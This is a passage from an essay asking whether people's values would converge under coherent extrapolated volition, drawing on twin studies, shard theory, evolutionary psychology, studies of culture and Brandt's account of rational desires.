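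This correction may also remove some learning. Kandler and colleagues asked four questions about each attitude, and the correction keeps only what a person's answers have in common. Suppose a man prizes discipline because of a football coach he loved, but has no other authoritarian views. The correction would discard this real, learned value along with the careless answers.

Chance in biological development also makes identical twins differ. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) describes experiments on the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning. Researchers raised genetically identical fish, each alone in a tank, under the same conditions. The fish still swam at different speeds on their first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. No event in the fishes' lives accounts for this. Human twins could come to differ in temperament in the same way, and the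 difference would be counted as an effect of nonshared environment.

Researchers have also looked for the particular experiences that make siblings differ, such as unequal treatment by their parents. Plomin reports that after three decades, the experiences they can measure explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in psychological disorders. A similar figure for values would not show that experience hardly matters, because this kind of search can find only types of experience that push most people in the same direction. A first kiss, for example, has no such average effect, because what it makes a person fond of depends on where it happened. Plomin thinks the causes could be many tiny events, or differences in how two people perceive the same event, and that they may be impossible to predict.

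Some nonshared effects don't last. For personality, they correlate at about 0.5 with the effects measured five years later. A difference between Anna and Clara that disappears within a few years may come from a passing mood, or from a learned estimate that later experience corrected. Only the nonshared effects that last could be learned leftovers.

### Learning that counts as genetic

Twin studies also miss some learning, because when people's genes lead them to certain experiences, the effects of those experiences count towards heritability. Kandler and colleagues give the example of young adults with conservative leanings who choose news sources and friends that affirm them. They learn some of their politics from those friends. But an identical twin would probably have chosen similar friends and learned similar politics, so the twins' resemblance counts as genetic.

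The genes involved need not have anything to do with values. In a comment on another essay by Byrnes, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, a reader imagines someone who is genetically small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to this person, who therefore has more reason to learn to fear them. The fear would be heritable even if everyone had the same inborn rewards.

Twins may learn from each other as well. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of twins in the United States. The part of a person's pay that depends on which firm employs them looked substantially heritable, but much less so when they left out pairs who worked at the same firm. If identical twins also influence each other's values more than fraternal twins do, the standard formulas will count that influence as genetic.

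A value can therefore be learned without being unique to the person who learns it. Everyone learns a native language, for example, and its heritability in the world population is zero, since there would be just as many languages if everyone had the same DNA. But a child's native language is easy to predict from where the child grows up, and the child usually shares it with millions of other people. Authoritarian attitudes may be learned too, but if the 14% figure is roughly right, people with the same genes and the same upbringing mostly learn the same ones.

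The argument about diverging values depends only on learning that would have gone differently if different things had happened to the same person, which is probably much less than all learning. Even without such learning, people's values might still differ, because two people whose genes lead them to opposite politics disagree just as much as two people whose politics differ by chance.

### The dispute over shard theory

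In 2022 Geoffrey Miller argued from twin studies against shard theory, which holds that people build their values by learning from fairly crude inborn rewards. He took the theory to imply that these rewards are much the same in everyone. Differences between adults' values would then have to come from family, culture and other experience, but twin studies find that genes account for a good part of them. He also argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and learning then took over, heritability should fall as people grow up, but for many traits it rises. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

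Quintin Pope was surprised by this reading, since he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Pope also saw no reason to think that everyone has the same reward circuitry. People have bred foxes to be tame, which suggests that foxes inherit differences in what they find rewarding, and he expected the same of humans. Since the reward system keeps working throughout life, the influence of genes need not fade after birth.

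Byrnes explained why heritability might even rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. She won't be an authoritarian child, but by adulthood she has read more and met many more people, so she has probably come across such ideas and taken to them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares this process to shaking a jar. Moving house, changing jobs and falling in love make people try out many ways of living, and they tend to settle into the ones that suit their reward functions.

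Parents have limited power to keep a child who finds defiance rewarding from becoming more defiant. They can praise the child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But every defiant thought is rewarding, and the child may have perhaps thousands of them a day.

Authoritarianism is one of the attitudes that Kandler and colleagues measured. For much the same reason as Byrnes, they predicted that genes would account for more of the variation among twins aged about 27 than among twins aged about 15, but they found no significant increase. For authoritarianism, the effect of surroundings that only twins share with each other grew instead. The age groups consisted of different people, so the study could have missed a modest rise. The evidence for political attitudes is mixed, because earlier studies of general conservatism did find a rise, from little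 genetic influence in adolescence to substantial influence after the age of 21.

Miller's evidence doesn't refute shard theory, because genes can shape values by shaping what people learn. But if Byrnes is right, the theory gives less support to the idea that different reward histories make people's values diverge. In the fishing example, Clara would return to fishing if her life had enough upheaval, and both twins would end up with whatever their shared reward function favours.

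It is hard to say how much upheaval is enough. Byrnes accepts that some early learning persists, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. One reader objected that the range of possible lives is so large that getting from one part of it to another may take more than a lifetime. Moving to a new city might also lead Anna to discover that she likes sketching, but it gives her no reason to stop loving the river.

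### Living through a depression or a recession

Twin studies usually can't identify which experience made two people differ. Economists have instead started from a known event and looked for its effects on the people who lived through it.

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. People of different ages had lived through different stretches of stock market history, which for the oldest included the Great Depression. Those who had experienced lower returns over their lives reported being less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, and those who owned some invested a smaller share of their savings in them. Recent returns mattered more than distant ones, as expected from the update rule.

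People who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take risks, but this may partly reflect their beliefs rather than their desires. They were also more pessimistic about future returns, and anyone who expects stocks to do badly has a reason to avoid them, however much they enjoy risk. Similarly, people who had experienced low returns on bonds were less likely to own bonds. This looks more like a set of learned estimates about particular investments than a general dislike of risk. Better information about markets could correct such estimates, so this part of the difference should disappear in an extrapolation. The surveys can't rule out that some people also came to dislike risk itself.

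*Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) compared Americans who had lived through a recession in their region between the ages of 18 and 25 with those who had not. The first group were more inclined to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, favoured more government redistribution, and tended to vote for left-wing parties. The effects were long-lasting, and data from 37 countries showed a similar pattern.

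The view about luck is a belief, and it could explain the rest. Someone who thinks the poor are mostly unlucky may support redistribution because they want fairness, and someone who thinks the poor are mostly idle may oppose it for the same reason. These two people could have the same intrinsic desire and differ only in a factual belief, as in the example of Fred choosing the wrong box. But a recession might also make young people care more about the poor for their own sake, and that change could remain even if their beliefs were corrected. Giuliano and Spilimbergo's results fit both explanations.

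In both studies, many people had the same experience. Twins are the same age, so Anna and Clara would have gone through any recession together. Any desires it gave them would distinguish them from people of another generation or region, but not from each other.

### Culture as shared learning

Most twin studies take all their pairs from one country. Anything that everyone in the country learns from its culture adds nothing to the variation within it, so it can't appear in any of the three shares, not even as an effect of the home.

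Estimates made within one country can leave out large differences between countries. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) show this in *Worldwide Well-Being*, although they study well-being and not values. Within a country, genes account for about 38% of the variation in well-being and the home for almost none. Yet when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the national average ranges from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. The researchers simulated 2,000 pairs of twins in each of 157 countries, using each country's real average, and then pooled them all.

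Two Finnish twins may differ from each other as much as twins anywhere, but both are rather satisfied compared with the whole world. Pooling the countries therefore raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.50 for identical twins and from 0.19 to 0.34 for fraternal twins. With these correlations, the formulas give 32% for genes, 18% for the shared environment and 50% for the nonshared environment. The 18% is an effect of living in the same country, which doesn't show up when each country is studied alone.

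The size of the corresponding effect for values would depend on how much values differ between countries. Schwartz's scheme arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* reports that research in many societies has confirmed this structure, but that cultures differ in which values they put first.

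Average values differ less between countries than one might expect. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared national samples from 13 countries, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54, and found similar average rankings nearly everywhere, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three large sets of surveys and again found more agreement than disagreement between countries. Conformity was the only value that roughly fit the pattern one would expect if each culture taught it to its members.

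These results suggest that culture explains a fairly small part of the variation in broad priorities. They are weaker evidence of what people want in practice. Benevolence in Schwartz's scheme is agent-relative, since it is concern for the people one is close to, so two people can rank it equally and want to help different people. Two countries can also rank tradition equally and have incompatible traditions.

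Cultures can change quickly, too. Byrnes mentions attitudes to same-sex marriage in the United States, which shifted from widespread opposition to widespread support within a few decades, far too fast for genes to be the cause. Heritable attitudes can still change this way, because heritability concerns the differences between people at one time, and the whole population can shift while those differences stay the same.

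Yudkowsky's guess that most individual details would have little effect on CEV may be right about Anna's river, but it would be wrong about a desire that a hundred million people learned from their culture. If reflection left such desires in place, CEV would have to account for disagreements between large groups.

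## Whether desires inherited from evolution are shared and would agree

If personal history and culture push people's values apart, the desires they inherited from evolution are the obvious place to look for common ground. Biology gives good reason to think that nearly everyone has the same mechanisms behind these desires. But people who share a desire can still disagree about what should happen, and some evolved desires bring them into conflict.

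### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped those who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that complex adaptations must be nearly the same in everyone of a given sex and age. The female reproductive system, for example, depends on thousands of genes working together. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so if the necessary genes varied a lot between people, hardly anyone would inherit a working set.

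Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each present in 10% of people independently of the others. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Someone with all six would also struggle to pass the adaptation on. If they had one copy of each gene and their partner had none, each child would have a (½)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of inheriting all six.

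Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve gene by gene. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until nearly everyone has it, and a second gene that depends on it becomes worth having only after that. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the second gene could start spreading when only 20% of people had the first, with a fifth of the advantage, as long as it did no harm without it. This is a fair correction for two genes, but if an adaptation needed dozens, almost no one would have them all unless most of them were already common. Yudkowsky's example is that one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

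Tooby and Cosmides allow some exceptions. Men and women differ in complex ways, but both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. A single gene can also make a useful difference by itself, as with the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Some traits help only while they are rare, so selection never makes them universal. Aggressive "hawks" may do well among peaceful "doves" until they start meeting other hawks. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected that many human personality types persist in this way. Tooby and Cosmides think that evolution would more often make a person's aggression depend on circumstances, because a switch set at conception can't respond to where the person ends up living.

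This argument has to be consistent with the twin studies, which attribute a good part of the variation in values to genes. Tooby and Cosmides explain the variation mainly by disease. Parasites breed quickly and adapt to the proteins that are common among their hosts, so people with unusual proteins fall ill less often, and selection keeps many versions in circulation. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house can't spread to the other two. As a side effect, the varied proteins make the same mental machinery respond a little more strongly in some people than in others. Everyone might have the same mechanism for aggression, while some people have a "shorter fuse". A twin study would detect those differences but not the mechanism itself, since it doesn't vary.

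Tooby and Cosmides also report that about 85% of human genetic variation is between members of the same group, and only 15% between groups. So if people inherit different strengths of desire, those strengths probably vary much more among neighbours than between nations.

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a list of over a hundred traits that appear in every known culture, including telling stories, making promises, keeping secrets and being sexually jealous. The list describes cultures rather than individuals, so some people might never feel jealous. People could also have different reasons for many of the behaviours on it. Still, the list makes it unlikely that human groups have wholly different evolved desires.

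### Drives common to mammals

If the shared machinery is old enough, other species should have it too. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven identified in all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A young animal separated from its mother, for instance, feels grief, which drives it back towards company. These systems depend heavily on regions deep in the brain, below the cortex, that vary less among mammals than the cortex does.

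Sarma and Hay want to give a reasonable first guess about human values to an AI that learns them by watching people, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Mammalian drives could provide that guess even if people disagreed about a great deal. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), also presents the drives as a starting point that observation would refine.

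They also suggest, more ambitiously, that many conflicts between people or cultures may be conflicts between "positions" that rest on compatible values. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for dinner and another wants Italian. The first turns out to want something spicy and the second wants noodles, so they can both be happy in a Thai restaurant.

The friends can agree because their underlying wants differ and one meal can satisfy both. The example gives no reason to expect agreement when two people want the same thing and only one can have it. Spice and noodles are also not mammalian values. People presumably learn to love them, so if the friends traced their wants back to hunger, they would lose the information that led them to the Thai restaurant.

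Sarma and Hay suggest that some cultural values may stop mattering once other problems are solved, just as a family that escapes a war zone may no longer need the habits that kept it alive there. This is plausible for habits that people keep only as a means to something else. But a family that has come to value its wartime frugality for its own sake might want to stay frugal in peacetime, and knowing about the seven systems would not settle whether it should.

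### The same drives in different strengths

People with the same drives can still make opposite choices if the drives differ in strength. Suppose Maya and Jonas are each offered a prestigious job in a distant city. Each would gain 6 units of status and lose 4 units of closeness to family. Maya gives both equal weight, so the job is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her and she takes it. Jonas gives closeness double weight, so the job is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to him and he stays. They want the same things and agree on the facts, but each would be less satisfied making the other's choice.

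This difference in weights does no harm while Maya and Jonas each choose only for themselves, but some decisions apply to everyone. They would conflict if they had to choose between a society that rewards mobility and one that keeps families together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people would come to agree about what is good, treats such trade-offs as one of many "free parameters" in ethics. People could agree on which things are good and still want different futures because they disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for another.

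People also may not have definite weights for their values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes evolved drives as "vicarious selectors", or stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter, poisonous berry before selection can kill it for eating the berry. Evolution has produced many of these stand-ins for different dangers and opportunities. Heylighen argues that people can't put their values on a single scale, because they can't say whether, for example, sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times as much.

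If he is right, Maya may have no settled view about how much status she would trade for closeness. Extrapolating her volition would require working one out, and the answer might depend on what she thought about first. So shared drives could produce not only disagreement between people but also what Yudkowsky calls spread, or unpredictability, within one person's extrapolated volition.

### Wanting the same thing for oneself

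Differences in strength aren't necessary for conflict. Suppose that Ravi and Tom, two architects in one town, have exactly the same desires. Each has ten free hours a week, which he can spend with his family or on promoting himself. An hour with his family is worth 1 to him. He also wants to be the more admired of the two, so every hour by which he out-promotes the other is worth 2 to him, and every hour by which he falls behind costs him 2. If Ravi spends r hours on self-promotion and Tom spends t, Ravi's satisfaction is:

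(10 − r) + 2(r − t) = 10 + r − 2t

Each extra hour of self-promotion leaves Ravi better off by 1, whatever Tom does. The same is true of Tom, so both promote themselves for all ten hours.

| Who promotes himself for ten hours | Ravi's satisfaction | Tom's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ravi | 20 | −10 |
| Only Tom | −10 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

More knowledge wouldn't end this rivalry, because neither man is making a mistake. Each man most wants a world in which he is ahead of the other, and they can't both be ahead. Both prefer the first row of the table to the last, so they could agree to limit self-promotion. But that agreement depends on their love of their families. If they cared only about rank, one man's gain would always equal the other's loss, and they would have nothing to agree on.

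Natural selection is likely to produce desires like this. Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as something that helps the individual who has it, or that individual's relatives, to reproduce, so two people with the same mechanism will often favour different people. For example, they think everyone probably has a mechanism for sexual jealousy, which leads people to guard their own partners and interfere with rivals. If two men love the same woman, sharing this mechanism makes their conflict worse. Similarly, two mothers who each love their own child may fight over the last dose of a medicine.

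Much of this conflict would disappear if there were plenty of everything. Forethought observes that people care much more about not starving than about people in general not starving, but these desires stop competing when there is enough food. More medicine would help the two mothers in the same way. Greater wealth would do less to resolve conflicts over rank. Forethought points out that even people rich enough to build galaxy-scale art might want more of it than their rivals have.

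Learned desires could make this easier. Suppose Tom's history had led him to care about being admired by anglers, while Ravi still wanted to be admired as an architect. Each could then come first in his own field, because different reward histories would have given two men with the same drive different things to compete for. This case would reverse the usual contrast between evolved desires that unite people and learned desires that divide them.

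### What a shared drive leaves to learning

Many evolved drives seem to specify only a type of object. A baby is born ready to become attached to whoever looks after it, but its genes can't specify who that will be. Adults want respect, and they learn from the people around them whether respect comes from piety, money or skill at cards. A description of such a drive may therefore be true of everyone while leaving out most of what each person wants.

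Tooby and Cosmides distinguish between innate psychology, which they think is universal, and manifest psychology, which is what people feel and do. The same innate mechanism for jealousy, for example, can produce different results in different circumstances. A man who believes his wife is more attractive than he is might become suspicious on slighter evidence than a man who believes the opposite. Someone who has never had reason to suspect a partner may never have felt jealous.

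Tooby and Cosmides also argue that nobody can learn anything without innate mechanisms, because the environment affects a mind only in ways its existing mechanisms allow. This makes it hard to divide desires neatly into evolved and learned ones. Anna's love of the river came from both universal mechanisms, including whatever made her first kiss rewarding, and one evening that nobody else had. If we count the universal mechanisms as the evolved desire, then nearly everyone has it, but it implies nothing about the river, and the love of the river itself is particular to Anna.

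The first premise of the argument about diverging values is that nearly everyone has much the same desires left over from evolution. This premise is therefore safest when it describes desires in general terms, but general terms give an extrapolation little guidance. Even if people everywhere want respect, as they may, someone trying to give them all more of it would still have to find out what each of them counts as respect.

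### The view that ethics has no shared core

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) deny that people build the ethics of their cultures on top of a shared human core. They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished "thick" morality, the detailed morality of a particular culture, from "thin" morality, the little that different cultures have in common. In their view, people grow up with a thick morality, feel violations of its local rules just as strongly as violations of the rules that other cultures share, and can't easily tell the two kinds of rules apart.

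Leibo and colleagues therefore reject CEV. They think it treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They prefer to ask how people who disagree can live together, and their answer relies on norms and institutions for resolving conflicts, such as courts and legislatures.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives fairness as an example of lasting disagreement. People disagree about whether it requires equal shares, shares according to need, rewards in proportion to effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. The paper also cites evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

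A defender of common ground can accept much of this. People who can't tell by introspection which of their rules are universal might still find out by comparing cultures. According to the 2025 paper, people absorb universally shared thin principles as they grow up. This gives the defender some support, although those principles could be common because every society faces similar problems, not because people inherit them. The critics are also mainly discussing moral rules, whereas the claim about evolution concerns desires. People from two cultures might disagree about how to divide a harvest but share the same hunger, love of their children and dislike of being cheated.

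Evidence about education has limited bearing on extrapolation, since a few years of university are very different from fifty more years of growing up with everyone else. But it does count against the view that disagreements fade as soon as people know a little more. People with the same evolved drives have kept disagreeing so far, and anyone who expects much more reflection to change this needs a reason.

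Leibo and colleagues also have a good reply about thinness, which is that people can share a desire and still disagree about what to give up for it. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and preventing AI from killing everyone seems like a goal nobody would object to. Yet as they point out in the 2024 paper, people disagree about how much money and effort to devote to it when they could be caring for the sick or protecting what they hold sacred.

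### Whether people would keep their evolved desires

Reflection could also shrink the common ground. People who learn why sugar tastes good go on liking it, but learning what a drive was for can remove a person's excuse for acting on it. A jealous husband may take his anger as evidence that his wife has done something wrong. If he learns that evolution could have made him prone to anger on very weak evidence, he may trust the anger less and wish he felt it less often.

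CEV allows for changes like this because it extrapolates people as more the people they wished they were. Many people would probably keep their capacity for love and give up some of their envy. If they all made the same choices, reflection would leave them with fewer desires and less conflict between them.

People who share evolved desires might still disagree about which ones to keep. Anthony of Egypt, who went into the desert to be alone with God, would presumably have been glad to lose his lust and his wish for admiration. Alexander the Great would have wanted to keep at least the wish for admiration. Which desires people disown depends on what else they value, much of which they learned. So two people could begin with the same evolved desires and, after reflecting honestly, end up with fewer in common.

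Reflection might also give people desires they lack. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a pill that would make a psychopath care about other people. He argues that a psychopath who would choose to take it if fully informed still shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else. He says he would take such a pill if he learned that his own ability to care was damaged.

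Yudkowsky grants that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and his commenters pressed him on this. One asked whether he would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. Many gay people would refuse, and nothing suggests that they would be mistaken. So having an unusual form of an evolved desire does not in general give a person a reason to want the usual one. The psychopath would need some other reason to take the pill, such as already wishing to be a better person.

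### Three ways that reflection could end

After enough reflection, each person might hold different values. Alternatively, humans might converge on values peculiar to humans, and intelligent beings with a different evolutionary past would reach others. Or the convergence might extend beyond humans, perhaps because any beings that live in societies have reason to value honesty and cooperation.

Evolved similarity supports convergence among humans only if reflection doesn't magnify the differences that remain. The essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers how moral values might change if people reformulated them to fit a better understanding of the world. Small details could lead very similar values to end up far apart, or very different values could converge because they turned out to concern the same thing. Forethought compares people's present agreement to the closeness of walkers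 who have each gone ten metres from the same spot in different directions. They may be very far apart after a hundred miles, and humans have done very little moral reflection so far.

An example with invented numbers shows what it would take for humans to converge with each other but not with an alien. Suppose two people's values start 2 units apart, and an alien's values start 2,000 units from both. Suppose also that reflection multiplies every distance by the same factor, and that any two of them agree if they end up within 1 unit of each other. If the factor is more than ½, no two of them agree. If it is between 1/2,000 and ½, the humans agree with each other but not with the alien. If it is less than 1/2,000, all three agree.

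The more alike humans are compared with other possible minds, the wider the middle range, which is how the universality argument helps. But even very similar people start 2 units apart, so they need reflection to bring them closer. And if reflection is powerful enough to bring the alien into agreement too, the humans would have agreed even without a common evolutionary past.

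## What fuller information and reflection do to learned desires

Evolved similarity gives people similar values but not identical ones, so full agreement would have to come from reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* divides an extrapolation into three improvements: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with some gain in self-control. Each could remove a difference that learning created between two people, but it could also leave the difference unchanged or enlarge it.

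### What evidence and argument can settle

Suppose two people disagree about whether a dam would kill the trout in a river. One is 90% sure that it would, and the other is 10% sure. Three surveys each give a result that is nine times as likely if the dam is deadly as if it is harmless, so each survey multiplies both people's odds by nine. The doubter's odds rise from 1:9 to 81:1, or about 99%, and the other person ends up even closer to certainty. Robert Aumann proved a related result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If people begin with the same probabilities, update them correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal.

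This suggests an argument that people would agree a great deal under CEV. The extrapolated people would all reason perfectly from the same knowledge, so they would agree about every fact. Any remaining difference in what they want would have to come from their fundamental goals, which don't rest on beliefs about how to get something else. If those goals are the inborn ones that nearly everyone has, extrapolated people should mostly want the same things.

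The part about facts is persuasive, at least if nobody starts out certain of a falsehood. Fuller information would correct Clara's learned estimate that fishing is worth only 0.25. Anna's many Saturdays on the water are evidence that fishing is worth 0.5 to her, and therefore to Clara, since the twins have the same reward function. Their neighbour Ben, who hates sitting still, could accept the same evidence and stay at home, because he and Anna would agree that she enjoys fishing and he doesn't.

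But a goal can be fundamental without being inborn. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, calls a desire basic if no other desire currently motivates it, whatever originally caused it. He imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap before getting a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her desire is as basic as thirst, although nobody is born with it. Anna's love of the river is also a learned desire that has become basic. She and Clara could agree about everything that lives in the river and has ever happened beside it, and Anna would still want it left undammed. The argument from shared evidence therefore shows where disagreement between ideal reasoners would have to come from, but not that there would be little of it.

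Arguments have a similar limit. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family and gives up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The talk works because this person also cares about civilisation. Anna might vote for the dam for a similar reason if she learned that it would power a hospital. But she would probably still be sorry about the river, and if the dam could be built somewhere else, she would choose that site.

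### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Believing a fact doesn't always change what a person wants. Clara might accept that she would enjoy fishing and still feel no wish to go. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a more demanding test, in which people repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it is a thought experiment. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise. A wish for children, for instance, would be irrational if repeatedly picturing the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and squabbling would make it disappear.

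In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that Brandt wanted facts and logic alone to change a person's desires. He therefore excluded a therapist's prestige, moral language, rewards and punishments, and aids such as relaxation.

Brandt expected facts to change desires because he thought that people learn desires by conditioning and can unlearn them. The philosopher Adrian Piper describes Brandt's three methods of unlearning in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the original reward. In inhibition, the reward stops coming. In discrimination, a person reminds themselves how the thing they like differs from other things that resemble it. Discrimination matters most for Brandt's argument because a person can do it by thinking.

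Brandt listed four kinds of desire that he expected to fade. The examples below follow Piper's.

| Origin of the desire | Example | Fact that might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Wanting to be a stockbroker to satisfy one's parents | They care more about whether one is happy |
| Advertising or cultural bias, without first-hand experience | Disliking the idea of a low-prestige job | The work is satisfying in practice |
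| An untypical example | Avoiding all dogs after one bite | Most dogs don't bite |
| Severe deprivation in childhood | Wanting great wealth after growing up poor | The poverty is over |

In the first three rows, the person expects something false, which better information could correct. These desires look like learned estimates, and an extrapolation should remove the differences they cause. The last row is harder because a rich woman who grew up poor already knows that she will never go hungry again. As Piper points out, thinking about her childhood might even strengthen her desire for wealth, by giving her a reason to congratulate herself. Or the desire might be so deep in her character that nothing would remove it.

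Brandt also had to avoid classing too many desires as irrational. Piper gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk because, in infancy, it came with being looked after. Brandt would call the craving irrational if it crowded out friendship and other sources of comfort, since the adult would be treating an accidental connection from childhood as a necessary one. But almost any learned desire involves some such accident. Brandt saw that if a desire were irrational whenever, according to the theory of extinction, it might weaken, then a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother would both be irrational.

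His solution was to count a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *would actually* weaken it. Piper objects that this is no real restriction, because what would actually happen under imaginary conditions is just as hypothetical as what could conceivably happen. This seems too strong, since a glass would break if dropped and a cushion would not, even if nobody drops either. The objection is stronger as a practical point, because it is very hard to know, without trying the procedure, which desires would fade.

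Brandt's test also allows a person's history to affect the outcome. Sennett quotes his admission that some desires may resist every method of extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these count as rational. Suppose two women both love money for its own sake, one since she was six and the other since she was thirty. The same facts might remove the second woman's desire but not the first's. Their desires would then differ, though neither woman would be irrational under Brandt's theory. Sennett objects that even a compulsive eater's desire could pass the test if the eater knew all the dangers and it made no difference. He suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts don't affect, and Anna's love of the river seems to belong in it.

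A desire may also fade for reasons that have nothing to do with error. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner and losing the desire after repeatedly picturing where tripe comes from. He also imagines wanting to spend one's life with someone, but being unable to bear knowing every thought that person has ever had. The first desire gives way to squeamishness and the second to insecurity, and Hubin sees no reason to stop acting on either desire. Full information could also create a difference between two people who love tripe equally, by putting only the squeamish one off it.

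CEV partly protects against this, because it uses only the parts of a person they would want it to use. Someone could ask it not to test their marriage by making them imagine all their spouse's thoughts. But people would differ in what they asked to protect, partly because they had learned to love different things.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Brandt's prediction depends on how well people can unlearn things. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, people's liking for invented brand names persisted despite inhibition but weakened after counterconditioning. Brandt excluded punishments from his procedure, so he couldn't use counterconditioning directly. Vividly picturing an unpleasant fact might have a similar effect, though.

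Sennett raises a related doubt about Brandt's evidence, which came from successful therapies. Many of these combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, possibly because people take in information about their desires better when they are calm. If so, the success of the whole treatment doesn't show that facts alone would be enough. Drugs and conditioning can also change desires, and nobody concludes from this that the desires were mistaken.

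Even successful unlearning often doesn't last. Pavlov found that dogs gradually stopped salivating at a signal when he no longer fed them after it, but the response came back after a rest. Bouton (2004), in *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, reviews many later experiments with similar results. In one common design, rats learn in one box that a tone comes before a shock. The experimenters then move them to a different box and play the tone without the shock until the rats no longer react. When the rats return to the first box, they fear the tone again.

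The update rule can't explain this. If a signal has a value of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, presenting the signal ten times without a reward reduces its value to about 0.001. The rule stores only that one number, so it keeps no record that could bring the old response back. The rats must have kept what they first learned and added something to it, perhaps that the tone is harmless in the second box.

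People show the same pattern. Mystkowski, Craske and Echiverri (2002), in *Treatment Context and Return of Fear in Spider Phobia*, treated people who feared spiders by exposing them to one. A week later, more fear had returned in those who met the spider in a new setting than in those who met it where they had been treated. In a later study, Mystkowski and other colleagues found that less fear returned if people first recalled the treatment. This is encouraging for Brandt, since an ideal reasoner could presumably remember the relevant facts anywhere.

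For someone with a less perfect memory, the result of an extrapolation could depend on where it ends. For example, a gambler named Leo spends a month in a quiet house thinking about his losses until he no longer wants to bet. On the way home he passes his old betting shop, and the desire returns. Leo wants to gamble if the extrapolation stops at the shop, but not if it stops at the house. If there is no reason to prefer either stopping point, his volition about gambling has what Yudkowsky calls spread.

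These experiments mostly concern fears and expectations, so they are only indirect evidence about attachments like Anna's. But they count against the idea that enough contrary experience returns people to how they were before they learned something.

### Desires that outlive the beliefs behind them

The first of Brandt's four categories covers two cases. Someone may want a thing because of a false belief they still hold, or they may have begun wanting it because of a false belief and now want it for its own sake. Correcting the belief removes the desire in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

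*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* predicts that nearly everyone who learned all the facts would give up false beliefs that matter for the future. A commenter replies that this might not be enough, using the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. The zealot may have first wanted this because he believed God wills it, but the idea could since have become part of how he pictures a just world. He would then want sinners to suffer even after he stopped believing in God. Many people have learned such ideas from their religion, so desires that outlast the beliefs behind them could set large groups against each other.

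Learning where a desire came from can weaken it. An Arbital article describes a campaigner who wants to ban green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. A printout of the campaigner's emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and the campaigner drops the idea. This happens because the campaigner was wrong about the motive and disapproves of the real one. Neither is true of Anna, who has always known about the kiss and is glad of it. The rich woman who grew up poor may also know why she wants money. Whether that knowledge changes anything will depend on whether she is ashamed of the desire or proud of how far she has come.

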